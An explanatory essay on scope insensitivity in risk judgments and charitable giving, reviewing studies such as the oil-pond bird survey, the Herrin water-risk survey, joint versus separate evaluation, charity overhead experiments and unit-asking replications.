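# Restoring Sensitivity to Scale in Risk Judgments and Risk Communication

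## What is insensitivity to scale, and what would count as correcting it?

Scope insensitivity means valuing a problem, or its solution, nearly the same however many people or things it affects. A person might give as much to rescue a hundred villagers as to rescue ten thousand, or worry about a hazard that kills fifty people a year about as much as one that kills five thousand. Economists found this in surveys about the environment in the 1980s, and psychologists have since studied it in charitable giving, disaster relief and health policy. It matters most when the numbers are largest, with human extinction as the extreme case. Proposed remedies include putting two magnitudes side by side, restating large numbers in familiar terms, telling donors what their money achieves, and asking people to think harder before they answer.

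The opposite property, scope sensitivity, is the degree to which a valuation changes when the number affected changes. It is separate from how high the valuation is, and conflating the two causes a good deal of confusion.

### The bird study

When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Exxon could expect a claim for losses that have no market price, such as the deaths of seabirds that most Americans would never have seen. The usual way to value such losses was contingent valuation, in which interviewers describe an environmental improvement and ask people for their willingness to pay, the amount they say they would give for it. (In research on charity, the same term, or "willingness to donate", also covers what people actually give.) Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to find out how reliable the answers were.

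Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave questionnaires to 1,205 people at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaires described migrating waterfowl that die when they land in waste-oil ponds in the southwestern United States, and a proposed rule that would make the owners cover the ponds. Three groups received versions that differed only in the number of deaths the covers would prevent each year, which was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. On average, people said they would pay $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

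Exxon had an obvious interest in this result, but Desvousges recalled in a preface to the 2010 reissue that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. A companion experiment with 1,607 people had a similar result. When respondents could name any amount, they offered more to limit the damage from small oil spills alone than from all spills, small and large. These findings led a panel of experts advising the US government on such surveys to require a "scope test", in which separate samples read about different amounts of harm and the analyst checks whether their valuations differ accordingly.

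Psychologists trace the flat response to how people arrive at a figure. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, distinguish intuitive judgment, which is mostly automatic and based on feeling, from deliberative judgment, which is controlled and based on reasons. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argued that a dollar answer in a survey of this kind expresses an attitude rather than an economic preference. On their account, a reader of the bird questionnaire pictures something like a single exhausted bird covered in oil, and the feeling this arouses sets the amount. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. A rival account holds that people pay for a warm glow, the sense of having done their part, which also depends little on the number of birds. On both accounts, the number affects the answer only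 if respondents stop to reason about it or if something makes the number itself evoke feeling. These two routes overlap, since thinking about victims can also strengthen feeling for them, as Dickert and colleagues point out.

### A simple measure

It helps to have one number for sensitivity. Dickert and colleagues use a power function, which in slightly different letters is

valuation = a × N^b

where N is the number of people or things affected, a is the valuation of a single one, and b is the sensitivity. If b = 1, valuation is proportional to N, and ten times the victims bring ten times the response. If b = 0, N makes no difference at all. Values in between give a curve that climbs ever more slowly. A negative b would mean that concern falls as victims multiply, a pattern known as compassion fade. With two valuations, V₁ and V₂, of two numbers, N₁ and N₂, one can solve for b:

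b = log(V₂/V₁) / log(N₂/N₁)

For the birds, N rose 100-fold and the valuation rose by a tenth, so b is about 0.02.

A second study shows a more typical case and how easily such figures can be wrong. Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, analysed 237 interviews from Herrin, a small town in Illinois, about trihalomethanes, weak carcinogens that form when a town chlorinates its water. Respondents said how much more they would pay on their yearly water bill for a filter. Each person valued three sizes of risk reduction and was randomly assigned to a low range (group A) or a high range (group B). The means below are in 1985 dollars per household.

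| Group | Deaths prevented per 100,000 people a year | Mean willingness to pay | Share offering nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | $3.78 | 87% |
| A | 0.43 | $11.37 | 66% |
| A | 1.33 | $23.73 | 42% |
| B | 2.43 | $15.23 | 58% |
| B | 4.43 | $26.25 | 39% |
| B | 8.93 | $44.27 | 20% |

A widely repeated version of this result says that willingness to pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23 when the risk rose 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths per 1,000, which would make b about 0.2. The dollar amounts are right, but the risks should be 0.04 and 2.43 per 100,000, as in the table above and in Mitchell and Carson's original report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, *Valuing Drinking Water Risk Reductions Using the Contingent Valuation Method* (1986). The later paper mistakenly says "per thousand" in a few places, which may have contributed to the error. The risk reduction therefore grew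 about 61-fold while the payment grew fourfold, so b is about 0.34. At that value, a tenfold increase in lives saved slightly more than doubles the payment. If willingness to pay had risen in proportion to the risk reduction, it would have gone from $3.78 to about $230.

Carson and Mitchell present the study as evidence against insensitivity, and they are right that people in Herrin responded to the numbers. But b is too imprecise for its second decimal to mean much. The 95% confidence interval around $3.78 runs from about $1 to $6.50. When Carson and Mitchell drop the highest and lowest 5% of answers in one of their analyses, the two means become $1.13 and $12.70, and b rises to 0.59. Dividing each mean by the share of people who offered anything gives about $29 per payer for the smallest reduction and $36 for the one 61 times larger. Most of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from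 more people deciding to pay, and little from payers raising their offers, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of payers are not the same sort of people.

The formula also shows why an increase in giving does not prove an increase in sensitivity. If a moving photograph had doubled every answer in Herrin, the two means would be $7.56 and $30.46. Their ratio would still be four and b would still be 0.34; only a would have doubled. If the photograph had instead added a flat $10 to each mean, the means would be $13.78 and $25.23, and b would fall to about 0.15, which indicates less sensitivity to scale. The photograph would increase giving in both cases, but it would not correct insensitivity to scale in either.

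### Why two tests of the same people can disagree

The three groups in the Atlanta malls worked under separate evaluation, meaning each person saw and judged only one option. Under joint evaluation, a person compares two or more options seen together, and people usually appear more sensitive to scale. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, argued in the 2010 edition that separate evaluation is harder than shopping, because buyers in a market can see the alternatives. This relates to evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell without a comparison whether a value is good or bad, large or small. The number of waterfowl is hard to evaluate because hardly anyone knows whether 20,000 is a lot.

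The Herrin survey allows a comparison of the two kinds of test. Between the lowest and highest reductions that the same people valued, b is about 0.52 in group A and 0.82 in group B. Between different people, b is 0.34 when the smallest reduction in A is compared with the smallest in B, 0.36 for the middle reductions and 0.33 for the largest. Group A also offered $23.73 to prevent 1.33 deaths per 100,000, more than the $15.23 group B offered to prevent 2.43, apparently because 1.33 was the largest reduction on A's list and 2.43 was the smallest on B's.

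Carson and Mitchell attribute this to people strategically inflating their answer for the option they want the town to choose. A simpler habit, noticing only which option is small, medium or large, would produce the same pattern. Someone who does this can answer $10, $20 and $30 whatever the numbers are, and will look sensitive to scale in a test that compares one person's answers. Carson and Mitchell designed the survey to detect this habit, which they call "metric bias". If only rank mattered, A and B would have given matching answers at each rank. They did not, so magnitude had some effect, though rank evidently did too.

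So a test that shows each person several quantities can overstate how much the number itself matters, while a test that shows each person only one can understate how much it would matter to them if they had something to compare it with. The right test depends on the use. The single-quantity test is closer to a charity appeal, which people generally see on its own, and the several-quantity test is closer to a ministry dividing a budget, which sees its options together.

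The design of a test can even change the direction of the bias. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues reported that people saw more benefit in saving 4,500 refugees from a camp of 11,000 than in saving 4,500 from a camp of 250,000. This is proportion dominance, the tendency to give more weight to the share of a group saved than to the number saved. In their second study, people who were asked how many lives a treatment must save to deserve funding gave higher numbers when the disease killed more people. Both results fit what the team called "psychophysical numbing", in which people respond less to each additional life as the total grows.

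Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the two studies in five rounds with 4,799 British and American participants. The second study replicated twice, with effects of 0.62 and 0.24, against 0.55 in the original. These figures are partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in answers associated with group size after setting other factors aside. The refugee study did not replicate in any of three attempts. Participants instead preferred to save the *smaller* proportion, with effects of 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13, against 0.14 in the opposite direction in 1997. Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including the mode of evaluation, the way participants made the comparison, and their politics and knowledge. They did not settle the matter, so it would be rash to treat numbing as a fixed quantity that a technique reduces by a set amount.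 An experiment needs its own control group, and a result from one format may not carry over to another.

### Is proportionality the right standard?

The case for b = 1 is that it values lives equally. Dividing the formula by N gives the value per life, a × N^(b−1), which is constant only when b = 1. When b is smaller, the value per life falls as more people are in danger. In Herrin, for example, one of Carson and Mitchell's estimates of what residents would pay per expected death prevented fell from about $3.5 million for the smallest risk reduction to $113,000 for the largest.

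However, budgets limit how much people can pay, which is a good reason for b to be less than 1. Proportional answers from the mall shoppers would have ranged from $80 to $8,000, and few shoppers could afford $8,000. But budgets don't explain the bird study well, because most people willing to pay $88 could have paid somewhat more.

Economists also expect each additional unit of most goods to be worth less than the last, and Carson and Mitchell consider the bend in their curve a success for theory. But they add that under expected utility theory (roughly, the view that rational people weigh outcomes by their probabilities), payments for small risk reductions should stay nearly proportional to the size of the reduction over a fairly wide range, provided that the payments are small relative to income. Their own data were close to proportional only for the larger reductions.

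Dickert and colleagues note that a lorry of food costs much the same to send to one person as to a hundred, so the right sum to give need not track the number in need. They compare the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which affected some 3 million people and drew over $3 billion in aid, with that year's floods in Pakistan, which affected 20 million and drew $2.2 billion. That is about $1,000 per person affected in Haiti and $110 in Pakistan. The gap may be a scandal, but they caution that aid could have been cheaper or more effective in Pakistan.

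Some of the disagreement is philosophical. There is no agreed value for a life to start from, and John Taurek argued in 1977 that one person's survival cannot meaningfully be added to another's, so someone who can save either one person or fifty should toss a coin. Very few people accept this. A more common view is that if losses threaten the survival of a whole group, each further death may matter more than the last, in which case b should exceed 1.

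A less contentious test is whether people's choices match their own standards. Dickert and colleagues showed 41 people in Vienna graphs of possible rules for distributing food aid, and most chose the straight line, b = 1. A majority of the same participants then preferred a project that would feed 102 of 115 starving people to one that would feed 105 of 247. That choice conflicts with the rule most of them had chosen, though the inconsistency is mild because the sample was small and the projects differed by only three lives.

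Proportionality is therefore more useful as a reference line than as a target. Raising b from 0.02 to 0.4 would be progress on almost any view, but going from 0.8 to 1 would have to be justified.

### Four things a technique might improve

A technique may target comprehension (whether a person can say roughly how large a number is, or which of two is larger), feelings such as sympathy or worry, the amount given, or consistency with the numbers, which b measures. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another. A person can learn that 200,000 birds are a hundred times 2,000 and still offer $80. The identifiable victim effect, a reported tendency to help one specific person more than unnamed people in a statistic, concerns the amount given and is not by itself evidence about b. Unlike a charity, a regulator who wants consistency should be as satisfied with a technique that lowers the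 valuation of trivial risks as with one that raises the valuation of grave ones.

People in the preparatory groups could not judge whether a given number of deaths per 100,000 was large or small. For the Herrin interviews, Carson and Mitchell therefore drew a "risk ladder", a scale of familiar dangers with its lowest rungs magnified, and translated each risk into cigarettes smoked over a lifetime. They credit this careful explanation for the sensitivity they found. They may be right, but every respondent saw the ladder, so we can't tell from the survey how sensitive the answers would have been without it. Better evidence comes from an experiment they cite, in which Corso, Hammitt and Graham tested three visual aids with somewhat larger risks. Willingness to pay hardly responded to the size of the risk reduction with one aid, responded somewhat with another, and rose almost in proportion with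 the third.

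## Does comparing two magnitudes side by side help?

The simplest way to give an unfamiliar number some meaning is to put a second number next to it. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that this can reverse which of two items people will pay more for. He asked 116 students in Chicago to imagine they were music students planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

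Students who saw only one dictionary offered more, on average, for the intact one with 10,000 entries, while those who saw both offered more for the torn one with 20,000. The evidence for the first difference was weak (p = 0.1), but there was strong evidence that seeing both dictionaries changed which one students valued more (p < 0.001).

### Why the order reverses

Hsee's explanation is that buyers find some attributes easier to judge than others. Few students can tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is worse than a whole one. The cover has high evaluability and the number of entries has low evaluability, so a person who sees only one dictionary prices it mainly by its cover. Seeing a second dictionary beside it makes the number of entries easier to judge, because 20,000 is twice 10,000. The comparison helps little with the cover,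 which was already easy to judge. The entries therefore count for more, and if the buyer cares about them enough, the order of the two prices reverses.

A later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), identified what a person has to know before a number can affect a judgment. The researchers gave 294 students the application of a fictional foreign student named Jane, who had taken an exam the students had never heard of. The students rated her potential from 0 to 10. Jane's score and the information about the exam varied across twelve groups of about 25 students, and each student saw only one score.

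| What the raters knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without reference information, students rated all the scores nearly the same. When they knew the average, they separated good scores from bad ones but barely distinguished scores within each group. When they knew the worst and best scores, their ratings changed with each step in score, and the gap between their ratings of the lowest and highest scores grew from 0.7 points to 5.3. None of these students compared two applicants, so a range can supply a reference point, just as a rival option can.

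Hsee tested side-by-side comparison with 202 students and two compact disc players. One held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%; the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. All the students learned that less distortion means better sound. Those who saw only one player offered more for the 20-disc model ($256) than for the clearer one ($212), but those who saw both offered more for the clearer one ($228 to $204). This reversal did not occur among other students who also learned that most players range from 0.002% to 0.012%. They offered more for the clearer player whether they saw one ($222 to $177) or both ($222 to $186).

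The range mostly lowered the price of the worse player, which fell by $79 when students saw that player alone. The price of the better player rose by $10. Making a number easier to evaluate can thus lower a valuation as readily as raise it.

### From dictionaries to lives

Hsee and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the bird study, in which the shoppers had as little basis for judging the numbers as the raters who knew only that higher exam scores are better. The theory predicts that payments would follow the numbers more closely if the same people saw all three death tolls or knew more about how many birds usually die. The review supports the first prediction with a 1998 study by Frederick and Fischhoff, who found that people were much more sensitive to quantity when one group valued several quantities than when separate groups valued one each.

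A 2013 paper by Hsee and others gives a cleaner example. People who saw only one of the numbers offered no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100, while people who saw both offered almost twice as much for 200. Seeing both numbers raised b, the measure of scope sensitivity, from about 0 to nearly 1.

That is a large change, but people who see 100 and 200 together can double their first answer without thinking about bears, much as some residents of Herrin seem to have answered by rank. The comparison also doesn't help them judge whether the first amount was sensible.

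The theory also accounts for proportion dominance. Hsee and colleagues imagine one programme that saves 20% of the 50,000 endangered birds in a forest and another that saves 80% of 5,000. The first saves 10,000 birds and the second 4,000, yet they expect people to rate the second more favourably when each person sees only one programme. Few readers know whether 10,000 birds is many, but 20% sounds low and 80% sounds high. The review also cites work by Jonathan Baron in which this preference for high proportions was stronger in separate evaluation than in joint evaluation.

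People who see only one problem usually still compare it with something. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked people about multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing in Asian coral reefs. Importance ratings were higher for the fishing when each person saw only one problem, but higher for the cancer when people saw both. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people judge a problem against others of its kind. Myeloma looks minor among human diseases, cyanide fishing looks serious among threats to wildlife, and the difference between the two kinds becomes obvious only when people see both. A hazard can therefore rank high in public concern partly because people compare it with less serious ones.

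Hsee and colleagues point out that judging options side by side and judging them separately are ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones. Unit asking uses this kind of sequential comparison by asking people about one recipient before the whole group.

Economists have recently proposed a similar remedy for a wider problem. Benjamin Enke and colleagues call it "behavioral attenuation", the tendency of decisions to respond too weakly to the quantities that ought to drive them. *Additional Information*, a preregistered plan from this line of work, describes a joint-evaluation treatment for two tasks. In one, people decide how much to save at different interest rates, and in the other, they divide resources among projects that differ in efficiency. Before the first round, treated participants say what they would do at the highest and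 lowest values, and they see those two answers on screen in every later round. The plan calls for 400 participants, half of them in control groups.

The researchers wrote the plan before collecting any data, so it describes a design but no results. One strength of the design is that people supply their own points of comparison. However, participants could simply space their later answers between the two displayed ones, so a steeper response would not by itself prove a better grasp of interest rates. And if the two opening answers are already too close together, displaying them might keep the later answers too close together as well.

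### Administrative costs against lives saved

A charity's overhead ratio, the share of its spending that goes on administration, is easy to evaluate because people know the scale runs from 0 to 100%. The number of lives that $1,000 saves has no such scale. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) asked whether donors favour low overheads because the ratio is easier to evaluate. They recruited Americans online and asked them about hypothetical donations of up to $500.

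In the first study, with 94 people, charity A spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest. Charity B spent $50 and saved two. The lives saved already reflected the administrative costs, so donors could ignore overhead when judging how many lives a donation would save. People who saw only one charity offered more to B ($254) than to A ($156), while people who saw both offered more to A ($310) than to B ($102).

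The average offer per charity was almost the same whether people saw one charity ($205) or both ($206). Comparison shifted money towards the more effective charity. People who saw both offered more in total because they were offering money to two charities.

A second study, with 201 people, varied overhead separately from lives saved. Three charities each saved five lives per $1,000 but had different overheads, while a fourth, charity D, saved two and had a low overhead. Some participants saw one charity, and others saw D beside one of the other three.

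| Charity | Overhead | Lives saved per $1,000 | Mean offer when seen alone | Mean offer when seen with D | Mean offer to D in that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5 | $284 | $358 | $60 |
| B | 30% | 5 | $192 | $294 | $143 |
| C | 90% | 5 | $117 | $241 | $161 |
| D | 5% | 2 | $316 | | |

Charities A and D give the clearest test because they differ only in lives saved. When each charity was shown alone, D received slightly more than A, but the difference was well within chance. When they were shown together, A received six times as much as D for saving two and a half times as many lives, so b is nearly 2, which is steeper than proportional. But participants were dividing a fixed maximum of $500, and someone who wanted to save as many lives as possible would give all of it to A. The way people split a budget shows which option they prefer and roughly how strongly, but not how much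 they value saving five lives compared with two, so a b from such a task should not be listed with a b from the bird study.

Overheads still mattered when people could compare charities. Charity D received $161 when compared with a charity that had a 90% overhead, but only $60 when compared with one that had the same low overhead as its own. The preference for C over D just missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). Caviola and colleagues conclude that people value low overheads for their own sake, though less than they value lives. They add that donors may instead see a high overhead as a sign of waste or corruption.

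Results were weaker for a less emotional cause. When 84 people judged charities that cut carbon dioxide emissions by 500 or 200 tonnes per $1,000, those who saw one charity again favoured low overhead, by $230 to $129. Those who saw both favoured the more effective charity, by $240 to $181, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Caviola and colleagues suggest that 500 tonnes may not have seemed very different from 200. If so, people who see two numbers side by side can tell which is larger but still have to work out whether the difference matters.

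In the last study, 143 people saw one charity with a 5% overhead that saved two lives. Those who read that it saved "2 lives" offered $287, while those who read that it saved two of every ten people at risk offered $224. Caviola and colleagues take this as evidence that a ratio makes effectiveness easier to evaluate. However, the ratio makes it easier to evaluate the share of people rescued, which could encourage proportion dominance as easily as it corrects insensitivity to the number of lives.

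### Numbers against other reasons to help

Few people would defend putting low overheads ahead of saving lives. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation*, set the number of lives against a wider range of considerations. In his ten studies, 9,187 participants read about medical projects that cost the same. The seven effects were the identifiable victim effect, proportion dominance, and the tendencies to favour one's own group, the young, the blameless, women, and people who are ill now over people who will be ill later.

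Some participants rated a single project from 0 to 100 and said what share of a budget it should get. Others saw two projects, rated both and divided money between them, and a third set had to choose one of the two. Erlandsson ran each comparison in a "weak" form, in which both projects treated the same number of patients, and a "strong" form, in which the project with the supposedly attractive feature treated fewer. The strong form matters most for scope, because preferring the featured project then means saving fewer lives. The table gives the results for the strong form, with the smaller group first.

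| Smaller group against larger group | Mean ratings, seen separately | Mean ratings, seen together | Share choosing the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 in need, or 6 of 100 | 73 and 44 | 80 and 63 | 46% |
| 4 of 5 in need, or 6 of 100 | 74 and 50 | 70 and 58 | 38% |
| 1 relative, or 3 strangers | 70 and 63 | 71 and 76 | 70% |
| 4 Americans, or 6 Poles | 68 and 72 | 71 and 75 | 47% |
| 1 identified child with cancer, or 3 unidentified | 80 and 80 | 63 and 87 | 13% |
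| 1 identified Covid-19 patient, or 3 unidentified | 56 and 60 | 49 and 77 | 13% |
| 4 patients now, or 6 in a year | 69 and 70 | 80 and 71 | 80% |
| 4 children, or 6 adults | 65 and 67 | 74 and 76 | 60% |
| 4 patients with healthy habits, or 6 who smoke, drink and overeat | 65 and 65 | 63 and 69 | 59% |
| 4 women, or 6 men | 67 and 71 | 66 and 73 | 31% |

Side-by-side comparison helped the larger group most when the alternative was an identified person. When people judged the options separately, one named patient did about as well as three unnamed ones. When people saw both options together, the three patients scored more than 20 points higher, and about 87% of people chose them. Comparison weakened the preference for high proportions in ratings but did not eliminate it. The preference disappeared when people divided money, and in forced choice a slight majority favored the lower proportion,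 though this difference was not reliable.

Seeing two projects side by side led people to favor the smaller group of patients when that group was already ill. People who saw only one project rated treating four patients now no differently from treating six in a year. Those who saw both rated the project for four patients higher, and 80% chose it. Even when each project treated six patients, delay barely affected ratings made separately (73 now and 70 later) but lowered them considerably when people saw both projects (81 now and 58 later). Delay, like the number of entries in a dictionary, is hard to judge without an alternative, and comparison draws attention to it along with every other difference between the options.

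Erlandsson explains the pattern with a second property, justifiability, which he takes from work by Li and Hsee. An attribute is justifiable if people think it ought to influence the decision. Few people would defend giving a patient priority for having a name and a photograph, so they decide by the number of patients once they can see it. But many would defend treating the sick before those who are not yet sick, and they put that ahead of the number of patients. On this account, comparison favours whichever difference people feel able to defend, so it corrects scope insensitivity only when the competing attribute is hard to defend.

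Results also depend on whether people rate the options or choose between them. Participants who saw both options rated one relative below three strangers, yet 70% chose the relative. They rated six women and six men almost identically, but 78% chose the women, even though Erlandsson offered a random number generator to anyone who was indifferent. He suggests that people give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose, and that ratings let them express an equality they don't fully feel. An organisation that asks the public to rate programmes may therefore get a different ranking from one that asks it to choose.

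These numbers (six against four, or three against one) were much smaller than 200,000 against 2,000. Erlandsson notes this limit, along with the hypothetical decisions and the online, English-speaking participants.

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had earlier found a related pattern with one identified child and a group of identified children. As Erlandsson recounts their 2005 study, people who read only about the single child gave more than people who read only about the group. When people saw both appeals, the two received equal amounts, and when they had to choose one, they more often chose the group. Equal amounts still leave each child in the group with less than the single child. The amounts can become equal because the group receives more or because the single child receives less, and a charity needs to know which before it prints both appeals on one page.

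### Which judgment deserves more trust?

The best support for treating the joint judgment as correct and the separate judgment as an error comes from cases in which one option is better by any standard. In experiments by Hsee (1998), some people saw only a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware, and others saw only a larger set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. Those who saw the smaller set valued it more highly than the others valued the larger set. People who saw both sets preferred the larger. The joint judgment is right here, because the buyer can throw the broken pieces away.

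Hsee and colleagues also cite a study in which people recalled one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The two decisions differed most in whether people had considered alternatives. This is weaker support, since hindsight may affect how people remember a decision they regret.

A sceptic could reply that joint evaluation merely shows participants what the researcher wants, because if two appeals differ only in the number of bears, the number is evidently the point. Bazerman and colleagues make a related proposal that people who see one option follow what they want, while a comparison pushes them towards what they think they should do. Hsee and colleagues find this explanation plausible for choices between money and fairness, but point out that it can't explain why information about the range of distortion removed the reversal for disc players.

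Erlandsson's results are also hard for the sceptic to explain. If comparison simply signalled "save the most lives", participants should not have moved towards helping four patients now over six later. Still, nearly all of this evidence consists of hypothetical answers, which people can adjust without consequence. Real donations would better test whether people mean what they say when they see both options.

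Another objection is that comparison exaggerates differences nobody would notice otherwise. Hsee and Zhang named this "distinction bias" in 2004, but the 1999 review had already described it. The review gives the example of a shopper choosing between two pairs of loudspeakers, one attractive and one ugly but with slightly better sound. In the shop, the difference in sound is obvious, and the shopper buys the ugly pair. At home, with no other pair for comparison, the shopper doesn't notice the better sound but still sees the ugly speakers.

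This argument works better for loudspeakers than for lives. A shopper's own experience determines whether a purchase was worthwhile, but the value of saving five people instead of two does not depend on whether the donor can feel the difference. Hsee and colleagues also say that joint evaluation is probably better when the goal is to pick the objectively most valuable option. The objection still has some force when the estimates are rough. If one charity claims to save 5.1 lives per $10,000 and another claims 4.9, a table will make the first look better, even though the uncertainty in both figures may be many times larger than the difference between them.

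In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) doubts that either separate or joint evaluation is generally reliable. In a passage quoted in a Conversable Economist (2018) blog post of the same name, he writes that separate evaluation may lead people to ignore something that matters because they can't evaluate it, and that joint evaluation may lead them to give "excessive weight" to something that doesn't matter because they can now compare it. A seller with a weak product can exploit either mode, by showing the product alone and stressing whatever buyers can judge at a glance, or by showing it beside a rival and inviting comparison on the one dimension where it is better.

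Research on public policy supports his view. Davidai and Shafir (2018), in *Are 'nudges' getting a fair shot?*, studied attitudes to nudges, policies that steer behaviour without much deliberation, for instance through a default option. People who compared nudges with traditional policies such as information campaigns strongly preferred the traditional ones. The preference was much weaker when people judged each policy separately. Nudges are often more effective, so comparison could lead people to favour the less effective policy. But when participants learned how effective the policies were, they were willing to endorse nudges even when comparing the policies directly.

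Sunstein is right that neither joint nor separate evaluation is better in general, but there can be good reason to choose one in a particular case. One test is whether people would, on reflection, want to count the attribute that gains weight. The number of lives saved passes for almost everyone, while the size of a charity's administrative budget mostly fails once the number of lives saved is known. A comparison of hazards or charities should therefore show the number of people affected, how certain that number is, and anything else that ought to matter, such as delay. A table that leaves out effectiveness can make judgments worse.

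Getting people to compare at all remains difficult. Charities rarely print a more effective rival's results beside their own, so Caviola and colleagues suggest that websites recommending charities show the results side by side. Eldar Shafir has described a different problem for governments. Officials write guidelines by comparing cases, but the events those guidelines govern usually happen one at a time. For example, a health ministry may rank ten hazards sensibly in a table when the public has heard of only one of them.

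## Does breaking a large number into units help?

Unit asking has donors say what they would give to help one recipient before they decide what to give the whole group. Their first answer gives them a comparison when there is no rival option. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) presented the method in *Unit Asking* as a nearly free way to raise donations, and it usually does raise them. However, the most direct tests so far suggest that it doesn't make donations scale with the number of recipients.

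### One child before twenty

In the original experiment, people imagined that Christmas was near and that the principal of a local kindergarten, whom they knew and trusted, had emailed them for help. The kindergarten had 20 children from low-income families with little money for presents. The appeal included a picture of one child and said that even a few dollars would help. People in the control group entered the amount they would give for the 20 children. People in the unit-asking group first thought about one such child and said how much they would hypothetically donate to help that child. On the next page, they thought about all 20 children and entered the amount they agreed to give, and only this second amount counted as their donation.

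The experiment had 180 participants, according to *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research. The control group offered about $18 on average and the unit-asking group about $49.

Hsee and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that donors are insensitive to scope at first and then consistent about it. Another group, who heard only about one child, showed this insensitivity by offering about $15, nearly as much as others offered for 20 children. A donor who starts with one child therefore names a sum they might have offered for the whole class, and this sum becomes an anchor, a starting point for the next answer. Offering the same sum for 20 children would imply that the other 19 count for nothing, so the donor raises it.

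The donors were only partly consistent, however. If the unit-asking group's first answers also averaged $15, giving every child the same amount would have meant offering $300. Going from $15 to $49 gives a b of about 0.4, compared with 0.06 between the separate groups who offered $15 and $18. Since the 0.4 is based on two answers from the same people, part of it may come from answering by rank, as in Herrin.

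Unit asking therefore raises money by relying on the insensitivity it is meant to correct. A donor who already gave in proportion to the number of children would offer 90 cents for one child and $18 for 20, so the extra question would change nothing. The method raises the most from donors who offer far more for one child than a proportional share of what they would otherwise give the group.

Hsee and colleagues also tested unit asking in two real fundraisers. In one, 320 employees of a Chinese company could donate to 40 pupils in rural Sichuan. In the other, 101 wealthy business students could donate anonymously to support the research of 70 doctoral students. The Association for Psychological Science reports that donations rose by about 90% and over 500%. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in a replication also called *Unit Asking*, give ratios that work out to increases of 65% and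 344%. The two accounts disagree on the size of the increases, but both show that real donations rose substantially. The researchers suspect that the effect was larger among the business students because wealthy people have more elastic budgets.

### An older version of the question

The idea goes back to *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996), which reports 11 experiments on why people ignore quantity. According to Karlsson and colleagues, Baron and Greene asked people in one experiment what they would pay for one unit of a good and then for ten, which made the answers more sensitive to quantity.

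*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a related experiment on car safety devices. A device prevented either 1 or 10 deaths a year for every million drivers, and people said how much they would pay per year *for each death prevented*. Their answers were about the same for both devices. Multiplying these answers by the number of deaths prevented gives a total ten times as large for the better device, so b is 1.

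Baron's explanation of this result suggests that asking for a value per unit may not make people more sensitive to quantity. He and Greene concluded that people respond to how important a type of good is, such as safety from fatal accidents, and pay little attention to how much of it is on offer. Someone who thinks preventing road deaths is worth $50 may say $50 for a device that prevents one death, $50 for a device that prevents ten, and $50 *per death* for the second device. The last answer implies a total of $500, but only because the analyst multiplied it by ten; the respondent ignored the number of deaths each time. Baron reports that people did give similar answers to all three kinds of question.

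He also cites a study by Kemp and Willetts in which New Zealanders rated government services whose costs ranged from NZ$8 million for the national symphony orchestra to NZ$4,314 million for retirement income. One group rated the total value of each service and another rated its value per dollar spent. These are very different quantities, yet both sets of ratings correlated equally (0.55) with the logarithm of the service's cost. People apparently rated how much a service mattered and mostly ignored the words "per dollar".

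A per-unit question can produce proportional totals without improving the respondent's judgment, because the agency does the multiplication. This may still be useful to an agency that wants consistent values, provided that the value per unit doesn't depend on which unit the question uses. If people would say $50 per death, $50 per ten deaths or $50 per hundred, the agency's choice of unit determines the result. Unit asking is a harder test of judgment, because donors first say how much they would give to help one person and then have to work out for themselves how much to give for the whole group.

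### Does the increase replicate?

Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, repeated the kindergarten experiment twice, with hypothetical donations and online participants. He first used his own version of the appeal, without the picture, with about 100 people per group, and unit asking raised donations by 0.24 standard deviations (p = 0.089). He then used the original materials with about 150 people per group, and donations rose by 0.48 standard deviations (p < 0.001). The increase in the original experiment, which had only about 45 people per group, was 0.88 standard deviations.

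Unlike the original participants, Simmons's participants offered less for one child than for 20 in both replications when separate groups considered each number. Simmons points out that people who name a lower amount for one child have a lower anchor, which could weaken the effect.

Karlsson and colleagues ran a larger replication with 1,039 Americans in February 2020. They added two causes to the 20 children: 20 koalas rescued from a forest fire and 20 places where an organisation was fighting such fires. The donations were again hypothetical. Unit asking raised them overall (p < 0.001), and the effect did not differ reliably between causes (p = 0.11).

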